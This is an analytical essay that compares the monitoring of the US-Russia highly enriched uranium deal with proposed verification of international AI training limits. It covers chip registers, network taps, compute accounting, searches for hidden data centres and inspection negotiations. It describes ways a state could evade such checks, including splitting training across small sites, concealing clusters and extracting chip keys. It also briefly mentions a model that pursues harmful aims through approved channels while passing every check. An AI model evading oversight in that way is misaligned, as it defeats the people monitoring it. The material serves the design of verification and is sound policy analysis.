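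The failure rate would help the inspecting state tell falsification from innocent errors. At 3,000 checks a day, innocent errors would cause about one failure every three days, while falsifying 1 percent of records would cause 30 a day. But falsifying only 1 record in 10,000 would just double the failure rate, and the inspecting state would need months of data to be confident of the difference. Innocent errors therefore limit how small a falsification the checks can expose in practice, and reducing them may help more than adding checks.

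Stored records also let the facility repeat a failed check. If its own equipment caused the failure, the record will probably pass the second time. A wrong entry in the operator's log will fail every time, so people would have to find out whether the mistake was deliberate.

Judging content is less reliable than comparing hashes. The draft would let AI inspectors read sampled conversations in the facility and look for banned uses. Commenters object that these inspectors would raise many false alarms, and that a cheating party could hide violations among them until the other side learned to ignore the alarms. That objection seems right, and it favours rules that can be checked definitively, such as allowing only models on an approved list.

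Cankaya's draft leaves open what should happen after a failed check. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, then to more intrusive checks, and finally to a temporary halt of the computers concerned.

Even perfect checks would only confirm that the declared work ran and met the agreed rules. Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that reduce danger as a separate, unsolved problem. Another commenter on the draft adds that a model pursuing harmful aims through approved channels would produce traffic that passes every check.

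### Accounting for all of the chips' time

Even if the declared records check out, the same chips may also have done undeclared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes "compute accounting" for this, in which the inspecting state verifies what it can and then works out whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a violation.

A site with 10,000 H100 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspecting state can account for 90 percent of them, 720,000 chip-hours are unexplained. At full speed, that is enough for about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, so a hidden training run could reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about four months, or about twelve days at a site ten times larger. A fixed percentage therefore gives less protection as data centres grow. An agreement would do better to limit the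 total amount of unexplained computing. The uranium monitors would have needed a similar limit on unexplained HEU if tons of missing material had mattered.

Memory wipes and slow links between racks, both described earlier, could make unexplained chip time less useful. If verified inference fills nearly all of the chips' time, accounting for that time could also reveal hidden training without recomputing any training.

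Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of how such methods might support one another. They interviewed 18 experts and focused on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. In their framework, the inspecting state must establish four things: that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that they comply with the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no large data centre is hidden. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four.

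| Layer | How it would work | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Poor security record, and flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate total computing, and trusted computers recheck the declared part | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
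| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
| Intelligence agencies | States use their own spying and surveillance | More hostile, and hard for third parties to check |

Several layers would make up for one another's failures only if they failed for different reasons. The two layers that rely on external devices would probably share some trusted computers and recomputation software, which would make them less independent than their separate rows suggest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical layers until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, and the uranium programme also relied on having people on site.

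### Comparison with the uranium instruments

The BDMS measured uranium at a choke point, and the network tap does the same with data. But the uranium was diluted at the blend point, where the BDMS measured it, whereas a data centre does its computing behind the outside connection that the tap monitors. The tap would keep the results of hidden work from leaving the site, but Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it would not stop the work itself. For training, the important traffic stays inside the site, so the states would have to enclose the whole cluster in the monitored area or tap much faster internal cables.

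If Russia had kept some HEU away from the pipes, it would only have had more left to blend before reaching 500 tons. But in a compute agreement, whatever bypasses the tap may itself be the violation. Data can also leave by radio, over the power lines or on a storage device in someone's bag. The whole site therefore needs guards, sensors and inspections, and the American monitors never had to secure the Russian plants in that way.

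Agreed outputs carry over well to compute. The uranium monitors received an enrichment reading and little else, and the compute inspectors would receive hashes and a verdict. The verdict resembles the coloured lights of the information barrier that American laboratories built for plutonium. Cankaya's draft cites similar systems as precedents, including CIVET, which analyses radiation from a warhead and gives inspectors only a yes or no.

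A leak from AI checks would do much more harm, though, because the computers that check the workloads would handle entire models, whereas a careless uranium measurement might have exposed the size of one weapon part. The draft treats the loss of even a few bits from the facility as potentially serious.

Recomputation serves the same purpose as the BDMS's second signal, the slow marking pattern that tied the HEU to the product. It links a declared model and input to a particular output, and when it is exact, the link is tighter than the one the pattern provided. Rounding errors differ between chips and software versions, so they also help show which were in use.

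The American equipment marked the gas as it flowed, so Russia could not have prepared the result in advance. Sampling stored records lacks this advantage, but an optional feature in the draft comes close to providing it. The inspecting state would supply fresh random numbers during the computation, and the operator would have to combine them with the model's intermediate values to produce a fingerprint. A state that had not run the declared model at that moment could not produce the correct fingerprint.

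Checks on AI workloads need calibration, as the American uranium detectors did, because inspectors have to measure honest variation before they can recognise cheating. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold using honest runs on trusted hardware and found that differences between types of chip made the result less clear. The uranium laboratories could calibrate once for a few containers, but AI software changes constantly. Cankaya found that a major update to one of Nvidia's software libraries changed the intermediate results by 1 to 5 percent, so someone would have to repeat the calibration after many updates.

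The principle of simple equipment applies only in part. A tap with fixed circuits that hashes data without interpreting them would be about as easy to inspect as the BDMS, and the states could examine its glass splitters under a microscope. The draft would also make such parts easy to swap, so that either side could send one to a laboratory at short notice. The facility that repeats the computations cannot be this simple. The BDMS needed no comparable facility because a few detectors, shutters and ordinary computers could do its arithmetic.

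Compute also has no equivalent to the fuel cylinders, which the American buyer could weigh and test in the United States. The results of an AI workload go to the operator and its customers, so a rival state would normally receive nothing to examine. Even if it bought access to a model, it would learn only about the version on sale.

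## Tracking declared stocks and looking for undeclared ones

The American instruments covered a few points in a process spread over four plants in the Urals and Siberia. Between those points, the monitors relied on seals, serial numbers and paperwork. These can show that declared material is where its owner says it is, but they cannot reveal material the owner did not declare. A limit on AI training needs monitoring that can do both.

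### Following the uranium between plants

A seal shows damage if someone opens the container, though it can't stop them from opening it. According to GAO, American monitors could put tags and seals on containers of HEU and LEU and on some plant equipment. If a can of oxide left Ozersk under an American seal and reached Zelenogorsk with the seal intact and the same serial number and weight, the monitors could treat it as the can they had measured at Ozersk, even though they hadn't travelled with it.

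The seals mattered because the monitors were seldom at the plants. Where there was no permanent American office, they could make six visits a year of up to five days each, at most 30 days or about 8 percent of the year. Benton and colleagues report that five to ten monitors went on each visit and took an inventory of the containers then in process.

Russian accounting documents, which the monitors copied, covered the remaining days. They recorded the amounts of HEU and LEU in containers at each step, so a plant that secretly removed a container would have had to falsify several entries. If the container was due at another plant, that plant would have had to falsify its books too. But one Russian ministry ran all four plants, so their books were not independent.

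USEC, the American buyer, had independent records of the LEU cylinders it received, but for almost four years it gave them to the Energy Department only on request. GAO questioned this during its review. In March 1999 the department formally asked for monthly reports with both USEC's and the Russian plants' figures for each cylinder, and the first report arrived on 7 May. The department could then routinely compare what Russia said it had shipped with what USEC had received.

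In 1997, American monitors checking deliveries found a cylinder that did not meet the agreement's requirements, and the State Department refused to accept it under the deal. GAO does not explain what was wrong, and mentions only an unverified press report that officials doubted whether the LEU came from warheads. USEC eventually paid for the cylinder under a separate commercial agreement. It was one of roughly 1,000 delivered by the end of 1998, and held LEU equivalent to about 50 kilograms of HEU, enough for two warheads.

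The Americans also tracked natural uranium they transferred to Russia as part of the payment for the fuel. Once a year from 2001 to 2004, monitors visited the storage yard at the Ural plant and checked the serial numbers on the cylinders against Russia's list. The quantities matched every time. A count of AI chips would work much the same way, with inspectors checking the serial numbers on the equipment against a list.

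### Where the trail began

GAO found that the Americans could not follow the HEU through the whole process, because their access at every plant was limited. As described earlier, they did not see the weapon parts being cut. A larger gap came before the uranium reached Seversk or Ozersk, because Russia took warheads apart at four other plants and the agreement gave the Americans no access to any of them.

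American tracking therefore began with a sealed container that already held HEU. The Americans had not seen the warhead or watched anyone fill the container.

How much this mattered depends on the deal's purpose. The deal was meant to reduce both the number of Russian warheads, an arms control aim, and the amount of weapons-grade uranium, a nonproliferation aim. Weapons-grade HEU from a storeroom would have passed the same checks, and downblending it would have eliminated just as much bomb material, so the monitoring supported the nonproliferation aim well but the arms control aim only weakly. Russian officials told GAO in 1998 that access to the dismantlement plants belonged in other arms control agreements. American officials conceded that they were unlikely to get that access without a treaty under which both countries verified warhead cuts and exchanged classified information.

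About a third of the LEU shipped by the end of 1998, 496 of 1,487 tons, left Russia unmonitored, before the two sides had agreed monitoring rules for the plants concerned. It represented about 17 tons of HEU, or some 680 warheads. The State and Energy Departments told GAO that this was deliberate, because they wanted the uranium out of Russia while negotiators settled the details. That seems a sensible trade, since the LEU was going to American reactors whether or not anyone monitored the blending, although nobody could later verify where it had come from.

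### The uranium outside the deal

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning the declared items exist as described, and complete, meaning the state has left nothing out. Monitoring under the uranium deal covered only correctness, and only for the material Russia chose to include. The deal did not cap what Russia kept, and nobody searched for hidden stocks.

Outsiders had to estimate how much HEU Russia had left. GAO cites a US government estimate that Russia held 1,270 tons at the end of 1994. Subtracting the 500 tons in the deal leaves 770. *Russia's use and stockpiles of highly enriched uranium pose significant nuclear risks* (2017) puts the remaining stockpile at about 680 tons, close to the 700 that Rybachenkov had cited in 1999. The 90-ton difference equals three years of blending at the full rate. Russia's use of some HEU as reactor fuel may account for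 part of it, and errors in the estimates may account for the rest.

All such figures depend on a subtraction:

Undeclared stock = production − use and destruction − declared stock

Any error in the production figure becomes an error in the stock estimate. For HEU, that figure is a reconstruction of what secret plants made between 1950 and 1988. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates the world's unirradiated HEU at about 1,240 tons, so if Russia still has about 680 tons, it holds more than half. The estimates may become less accurate, since SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals.

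The uranium deal could work despite uncertainty about undeclared stocks because Russia had promised nothing about the rest of its stockpile. But a country could use undeclared chips to violate a ban on large training runs.

### Counting chips from the factory

The subtraction should work better for chips. Almost all of them were made in the past few years, by a small number of manufacturers that keep sales records. TSMC dominates production of the processors, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

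The paper uses a count by the research group Epoch AI, which puts the world's stock at 20.2 million advanced AI chips and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners that the count does not name, and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, investigators could probably trace most of these too, leaving about a million untraced, which is only 5 percent of the total but enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips.

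*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

The fullest plan for tracking chips is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities. It would then submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving any registered chip would require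 14 days' notice and approval from the agreement's technical body. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, because otherwise a country could report working chips as scrap and keep them.

Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory and continue through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Where monitoring was impossible, production would stop. The MIRI researchers cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. For thirteen years it let inspectors stay at the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes x-ray them. Chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles, so inspectors at a chip factory would probably need to check production records as well as watch the gate.

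Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places could narrow down the location without anyone entering the building. But someone who extracted the key could install it in another device near the servers and move the chip elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting that key as the main security problem.

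Even if factory monitoring and registers work perfectly, two weaknesses remain. MIRI researchers estimate that smugglers may already have moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so sales records show where some chips were sold but not where they are now. A country could also hide chips during the 120 days before the register is due. The uranium that left Russia before monitors arrived still ended up in reactors, but a chip hidden before registration could be used for secret training.

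### Why the draft agreement stops at 16 chips

The draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in writing, on site, before the runs began. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. The limits are deliberately low, to leave a margin in case better algorithms get more out of the same compute. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

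The limit on unregistered chips follows from the limit on training. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second when it calculates with 8-bit numbers, twice its speed with the more precise 16-bit numbers. If 16 of them run at half their maximum speed, they perform

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

and reaching the limit takes

10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

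The draft uses slightly more exact chip speeds and gets 730.7 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

The draft gives the same calculation for larger clusters. The table's last column draws on *How to Catch a GPU* for sites of 100 to 10,000 chips.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | What the site looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
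| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Substations and large transmission lines |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Cooling towers or large chiller plants beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | A 12-metre container |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Two servers in an ordinary room |

Satellites reliably detect sites of about 10,000 chips or more. But 10,000 unregistered chips could break the limit in little more than a day, so the MIRI researchers set the registration threshold at 16 chips. They acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and expect it to take two years to register every cluster above the threshold.

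A cheat could also combine many small sites. Twenty-four sites with 16 chips each would cost about $12 million and reach 10^24 FLOP in a month if splitting the work lost no efficiency. Splitting does lose some, but the methods described earlier for merging results less often keep the loss small. Under the draft, chips that work together over a network count as one cluster, so this arrangement would be illegal, but each site would look legal to an inspector who did not know about the others.

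MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit affects chips with more memory for the same speed. Nvidia's H200, for example, is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so the new limit allows only nine H200s. In a simulation, the change nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and required five times as many sites, though the simulation extrapolates to scales that nobody has tried. MIRI expects a secret training network to need tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each, which makes a leak very likely.

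The memory limit would not affect the 24 sites in the example because they use ordinary H100s. A network that small might well escape notice. The resulting model would be just over the limit and weaker than many existing models, so the low limit leaves some room for undetected cheating, at least until algorithms improve.

### Searching for hidden data centres

Cooling equipment can reveal large sites. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts, almost all of which leaves the building as heat. This usually requires cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site a tenth as large can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hotel. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which a program classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, though four sites are too few to show exactly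 where detection fails.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres use power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also have steady loads. The world probably has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the size of a 100-chip site.

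These figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a determined state could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. The MIRI researchers suggest checking aluminium smelters, because a smelter would explain the power lines of a data centre hidden inside it. Baker and colleagues add that underwater data centres would be hard to find through inspections, and recommend checking that declared data centres have no hidden rooms.

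Hidden data centres also need engineers, cooling technicians and suppliers, and the draft aims to make it safe for them to report what they know. Confidentiality agreements could not be used against them, countries would offer them and their families asylum, and retaliation would violate the draft's terms. Erben and colleagues also list whistleblower protection among the ways to verify training compute under the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to say how well these protections would work in a country where reporting a state secret can mean prison or worse.

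A tip could lead to a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected site at another country's request. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could watch it and search departing vehicles in the meantime. This would stop anyone from emptying a site of 10,000 chips, though perhaps not a room with two servers. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, enough to follow up good tips but not to search thousands of buildings.

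The approval rule is a more serious weakness. Every inspection would need the consent of all members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other country could respond by leaving the agreement, but it would not have seen the site. The draft models its inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. Even so, no member of the convention appears ever to have requested one.

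In response to the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI argues that audits, satellites, inspections and whistleblowers together make large covert projects hard to hide. That seems right for projects with tens of thousands of chips in one place. For smaller projects, *How to Catch a GPU* finds that detecting hidden capacity fails before the other parts of verification do. It adds that if every new chip came under monitoring, inspectors would need to find only the old ones. Their task would then get easier over time, because AI chips typically have a lifecycle of a few years, whereas HEU does not become obsolete.

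### Nuclear precedents for proving absence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more experience checking whether declarations are complete than the uranium monitors did. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, which the agency checks with more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol, approved in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including undeclared ones.

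The agency now evaluates each state as a whole. Its analysts work out how the state could obtain material for a bomb and what evidence each method would leave. They then check the state's declarations against inspection results, satellite images, trade records and scientific publications for inconsistencies. For example, if a state imports equipment that has no declared use there, it will have to explain the import.

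Depending on the evidence, the IAEA concludes either that a state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities or that all of its nuclear material did, which is called the "broader conclusion." It reports that in 2024 it drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both comprehensive safeguards and an additional protocol in force. For 61 others, its conclusion covered only declared material. A 2026 EU statement still puts the number at 75, with 63 under evaluation. Proving that a state has no undeclared material is slow even when the state cooperates and the material is rare.

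Inspectors also look for physical traces by wiping surfaces with cloths, on which laboratories can identify single particles of processed uranium. The IAEA used this method to find man-made uranium at three undeclared sites in Iran that it visited in 2019 and 2020, and years later it was still asking Iran to explain the particles. In 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea, partly on the basis of foreign intelligence. The government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

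Evaluating a whole state carries over to compute better than swipe sampling does, because a training run leaves no dust to collect. Analysts could compare a country's chip purchases with its chip register, its new power lines with its declared data centres, and the careers of its leading AI researchers with the projects it declares. Under the draft agreement, a central office would similarly combine declarations, whistleblower reports and national intelligence, while the United States and China would each make their own assessment.

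The comparison is limited because the IAEA's broader conclusion applies to states that have promised to have no nuclear weapons, so a single unexplained particle is evidence of a problem. The United States and China would each keep millions of legal AI chips, and inspectors would be looking for a few thousand undeclared ones. The IAEA does not attempt anything that difficult with the nuclear powers. For example, it does not verify how much HEU Russia or the United States has left.

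In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were too hard to detect. An AI agreement could likewise set a training limit that hidden clusters could not reach in a reasonable time. Two other proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s at half speed would need more than three years to reach. Satellites could then find most of the sites that mattered. But 10^27 is a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit, and according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most of the company's 2026 models took less than a tenth of it to train. Such a limit would be easier to verify but would restrict few of today's models.

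## How access was negotiated and how disputes were handled

The American monitors gained the access described so far gradually, over more than ten years of negotiations that ran alongside the deliveries and often fell behind them.

### From six pages to sixteen annexes

The 1993 agreement ran to only six pages and left the details of monitoring for later, according to *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004), an account by a senior State Department adviser. The two governments added a memorandum in September 1993 and a protocol in March 1994. The protocol created a Transparency Review Committee, where American and Russian officials worked out the rules for each plant. They wrote these rules into 16 technical annexes, which they signed between 1995 and 1998.

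The first two annexes, from July 1995, covered the committee and the notice that monitors had to give. The two sides signed eleven more over three days in April 1996, on subjects including individual plants, equipment, payments and the exchange of reports. The Americans could generally start work at a plant only once its annex was in place. At the Ural plant in Novouralsk, they began in February 1996, slightly before the signing, because negotiators had already initialled the text.

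Monitors first went on familiarisation visits to learn how a plant worked before anyone wrote rules for it. Of the 50 American visits up to March 1999, GAO counts 8 as familiarisation visits, 35 as monitoring visits and 7 as technical visits. At Seversk in April 1996, the monitors could see the glovebox where the metal burned, the laboratory and the packing area. According to Mastal and colleagues, this showed them that oxidation was taking place, but they wanted to see more, and in December the committee added the store where weapon parts arrived.

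There was a precedent for leaving the procedures to a later body. According to Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*, negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty found the rules for radiation detectors too complex for the treaty text and left them to a commission. *HEU Transparency Program*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory, reports that the uranium negotiators went further and wanted to avoid the "rigid verification procedures" of earlier treaties.

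However, each new plant or process needed a new or revised annex, which could delay monitoring. The Mayak plant began processing HEU for the programme in 1997, but the Americans could not monitor it until the two sides signed its annex in February 1998.

### The terms of a visit

Monitors were limited to six five-day visits a year at each plant and had to give 30 working days' notice. The Energy Department picked its teams from a list of 100 people, which it had drawn from about 150 specialists in uranium processing, instruments and accounting.

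Six weeks' notice gives a plant plenty of time to prepare. The Americans could avoid this problem only at Novouralsk, where they had daily access once their permanent office opened in August 1996. Two to four monitors lived nearby, usually for two months at a time. By March 1999, 55 people had served there.

The limit on visits to each plant seems to have stayed the same. Benton and colleagues report 24 visits in 2005, six at each of the four plants, and 184 in total since 1996. Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete* gives a later total of 359. At 24 visits a year, the extra 175 would take a little over seven years, which fits a programme that ended in 2013.

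The Energy Department spent about $44 million on monitoring in the five fiscal years to 1998, compared with the almost $940 million that USEC had paid Russia for the fuel by April 1999. Some practical difficulties were mundane. Monitors could not enter a nuclear plant without a dosimeter, a badge that records radiation exposure. Airport security staff sometimes took the monitors' dosimeters away, so Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory kept spares at two places in Russia.

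### What the $100 million bought

In the first months the monitors could only watch and read documents. In October 1996 the Russian atomic ministry agreed to a list of stronger measures:

- portable detectors
- access to the stores for weapon parts
- access to the chemical purification step
- observation of the cutting
- continuous instruments at the blend points

In December USEC paid Russia $100 million, and within the same month the two sides signed or revised six annexes.

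The payment was an advance that Russia would repay through later deliveries, so the United States got the additional access for little more than the cost of lending the money. The contract for 1997 covered LEU from 18 tons of HEU, or about 3.3 million SWU. At the original price of $82.10 per SWU, that was worth about $270 million, so Russia received more than a third of the next year's enrichment income early.

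In February 1998 the Energy Department reported that Russia had carried out 95 percent of the measures linked to the advance. That figure made the result look better than it was, because the missing measures included the continuous instruments and the observation of the cutting, which mattered more than most of the others.

Timbie lists the monitoring rights among several goals for which governments used the uranium deal as leverage, and considers the tactic successful but "inherently risky". The risk is that a dispute over one of those goals can stop the uranium shipments. The tactic worked for monitoring rights, probably because Russia badly wanted the cash and the United States was asking for more access to work that was already under way.

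### What the early start cost

About a third of the LEU delivered through 1998 left Russia before monitoring rules applied to it. This included all 186 tons from 1995, because the Ural plant, the only supplier that year, had no annex. The other 310 tons left between 1996 and 1998, as new plants joined the programme before their annexes were ready.

American officials defended the early start as a way to get uranium out quickly, and GAO adds that it let Russia begin earning money it badly needed. The risk was that Russia would ship newly made LEU, which Timbie says would have brought no nonproliferation benefit.

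The early start may also have weakened the U.S. bargaining position. Once USEC was buying the fuel, Russia had less reason to grant anything more, and it agreed to the stronger measures only in return for the advance. But waiting for the instruments would have delayed the blending. By October 2004, when the last blending plant got its continuous instruments, Russia had blended roughly 225 tons of HEU, assuming the usual rate. Negotiators might have moved faster if deliveries had depended on the instruments, but they would have had to move much faster to make waiting the better choice.

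### Why the first instrument took 28 months

Russia agreed to the continuous instruments, the BDMS, in October 1996, and the first system passed its final inspection in February 1999. Mastal, Powell and colleagues (2000), in *Certification of U.S. Instrumentation in Russian Nuclear Processing Facilities*, describe what happened in between:

1. In December 1996 the two sides agreed that the equipment would meet all applicable Russian regulations and that the United States would pay for certification.
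2. In June 1997 the Russian nuclear regulator issued a new rule on foreign equipment in nuclear plants, which required a safety review and then an independent review of that review.
3. A Russian testing centre wrote the requirements for the equipment, which the atomic ministry and the plant approved in May 1998.
4. The centre assessed the equipment against those requirements. The ministry and the plant approved the assessment in November 1998.
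5. A second Russian institute reviewed both documents, and the regulator then gave its approval.
6. Installation began on 11 January 1999. A joint committee inspected the equipment before anyone added the radioactive sources, and signed its acceptance on 2 February.

Installation took about three weeks out of 28 months. The Americans had also promised to follow whatever regulations applied, and six months later the Russian regulator issued a new one. There is no evidence that Russia wrote the rule to obstruct them, but a host that wanted to delay could use such a promise by issuing new rules.

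One shortcut helped. The Americans had already installed the system at their own enrichment plant in Paducah, and the Russian regulator accepted the American safety approvals in place of some tests of its own. A Russian delegation saw the equipment running there and practised installing it. (The certification paper dates this visit to June 1997, but the programme's 1999 account has the equipment arriving at Paducah only in April 1998.)

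Certification covered only the equipment's safety. GAO, which finished its review in June 1999, reported that the system was still not in routine operation, partly because the two sides had not signed a revised annex.

While waiting for approval of the instruments, the monitors used a simpler method at the blend point. The plants already passed their gas through orifice plates, metal discs with a small hole. When the pressure drops enough across the plate, the flow depends only on the size of the hole and on the pressure and temperature in front of it. Benton and colleagues explain that the monitors measured the hole before workers fitted the plate, put American seals on the bolts, and read the pressure gauges. This gave them a flow rate without any foreign device on the pipe, but only during visits.

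Installation at the second plant, Zelenogorsk, took even longer. The Americans had the system packed and expected to install it by the end of September 1999, but it did not start working until March 2003. One reason was a disagreement over which plants Russia had agreed to include. In September 1998 a Russian official called the Ural installation a pilot test and said there were no specific plans for the other plants. The Energy Department replied that the October 1996 agreement covered the Ural plant, Zelenogorsk and any future blending plant. The American interpretation eventually prevailed, since all three plants got the equipment.

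### Data, records and a rejected cylinder

Concerns about data also contributed to the delay at the Ural plant. GAO reports that Russian officials worried about how the United States would use the instruments' data. In February 1999, after the equipment was installed, the two sides still disagreed about how the Americans could remove or use the data. The certification paper does not mention this dispute, perhaps because three of its authors worked at the plant.

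The two sides had already agreed on how to share paper records. After each visit, the Russian ministry checked the accounting forms for classified information and then sent them to the Energy Department. From November 1997 it had two months to do so. Monitors could read a second set of forms, which contained commercially sensitive figures, only at the plant, but they could copy the relevant numbers by hand. By 2005 the BDMS was also supplying data to the United States, so the two sides must have reached some arrangement for sharing that data.

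In early 1999, the two sides also had to settle what to do if the instruments and the plant's records disagreed. Some disagreement was certain, since the flow readings could be off by 20 percent, or 2.4 tons of the HEU due at the Ural plant that year. Without an agreed limit, the Americans could have treated any difference as suspicious, and the Russians could have blamed it on the equipment.

Analysts routinely checked each returning team's data for missing entries and copying mistakes, then passed their questions to the next team, which raised them at the plant. Technicians could therefore handle most errors without involving diplomats.

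The dispute over the cylinder rejected in 1997 was more serious. The State Department sent its refusal on 27 October, and USEC did not pay for the cylinder, under the separate contract, until 1 February 1999, fifteen months later. Russia got its money, and the United States kept a doubtful cylinder out of the programme's total. As far as the public record shows, neither side had to admit being wrong. The solution worked because the cylinder could be separated from the rest and had value outside the deal.

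### Russian monitors in the United States

Besides visiting plants in the United States, Russia had a permanent office at the Portsmouth enrichment plant and access to documents that tracked the uranium to power stations, according to the Department of Energy's *Implementing HEU Transparency Measures*. Its right to visit extended to the fuel factories but not to the reactors.

Accounts differ on how often Russian monitors visited American facilities. GAO counts seven visits from 1996 to 1998, but Benton and colleagues call a visit in October 2005 the fifth. Both figures could be right if GAO counted plants and the later paper counted trips. In 2005, for example, seven monitors visited three plants during a two-week trip to the United States, which could count as one visit or three. Neither source confirms this explanation.

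On either count, Russia used its rights far less than the United States did. It had less to worry about, because the United States no longer needed new HEU for weapons and had a large surplus of its own, so it had little reason to enrich Russian fuel back to weapons grade. Officials at Portsmouth also told GAO that their federal licence prohibited doing so.

A compute agreement would probably not have this imbalance, because both states would be limiting the same activity and each would suspect the other of secret training. Both would want to make frequent visits but would find hosting them burdensome. That might help the negotiations, since each government would have to grant any right it demanded.

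### Getting equipment into data centres

In July 2025 *Verification for International AI Governance* estimated that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort to build the devices and the neutral data centre described earlier. Although the estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, the uranium record suggests adding time for approval, because installation took three weeks but came after more than two years of agreements, reviews and new rules.

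A data centre operator would worry that a foreign device could malfunction and cut off customers, or leak secrets. The Russian regulator had a similar worry about the effect of the BDMS on the plant. The Russian security inspection of the equipment for Seversk took 30 days. Inspecting a network tap would probably take much longer, because the tap would handle the data that the operator most wants to protect, whereas the Seversk equipment measured gas in a pipe.

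States could shorten this process by copying what worked. Each could first install the devices in its own data centres, under its own regulator, and share the results with the other side, as the United States did at Paducah. They could also agree on the certification rules when they sign, so that neither can add requirements later. Because AI data centres change their chips and software constantly, the agreement would need to list changes that don't require fresh approval, or the Mayak problem would recur every few months.

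Inspectors could cover part of the waiting period by sealing the operator's own equipment. The Russian plants owned the orifice plates, and the Americans only had to measure and seal them. The closest data centre equivalent may be a power meter or a slow network switch that inspectors examine, seal and check on each visit. A seal could not show what software the switch was running, so this method suits simple devices best.

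Notice periods would have to be much shorter too. By the calculation in the previous section, 10,000 H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in little more than a day, so a violator with six weeks' notice could finish a run and delete the evidence. A two-month review of records would also be too slow. Any review for secrets would have to be automatic, and one advantage of releasing only hashes and verdicts is that they could be reviewed this way.

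The design for hashing network traffic settles part of the data question by giving the inspected state an identical copy of everything that leaves. The design does not address the Russian worry about how the other side would use the data. Even the number and timing of hashes could show how busy a company's servers are, which would interest competitors and military planners. Before anyone designs the device, an agreement should therefore specify who may see the data and for what purpose.

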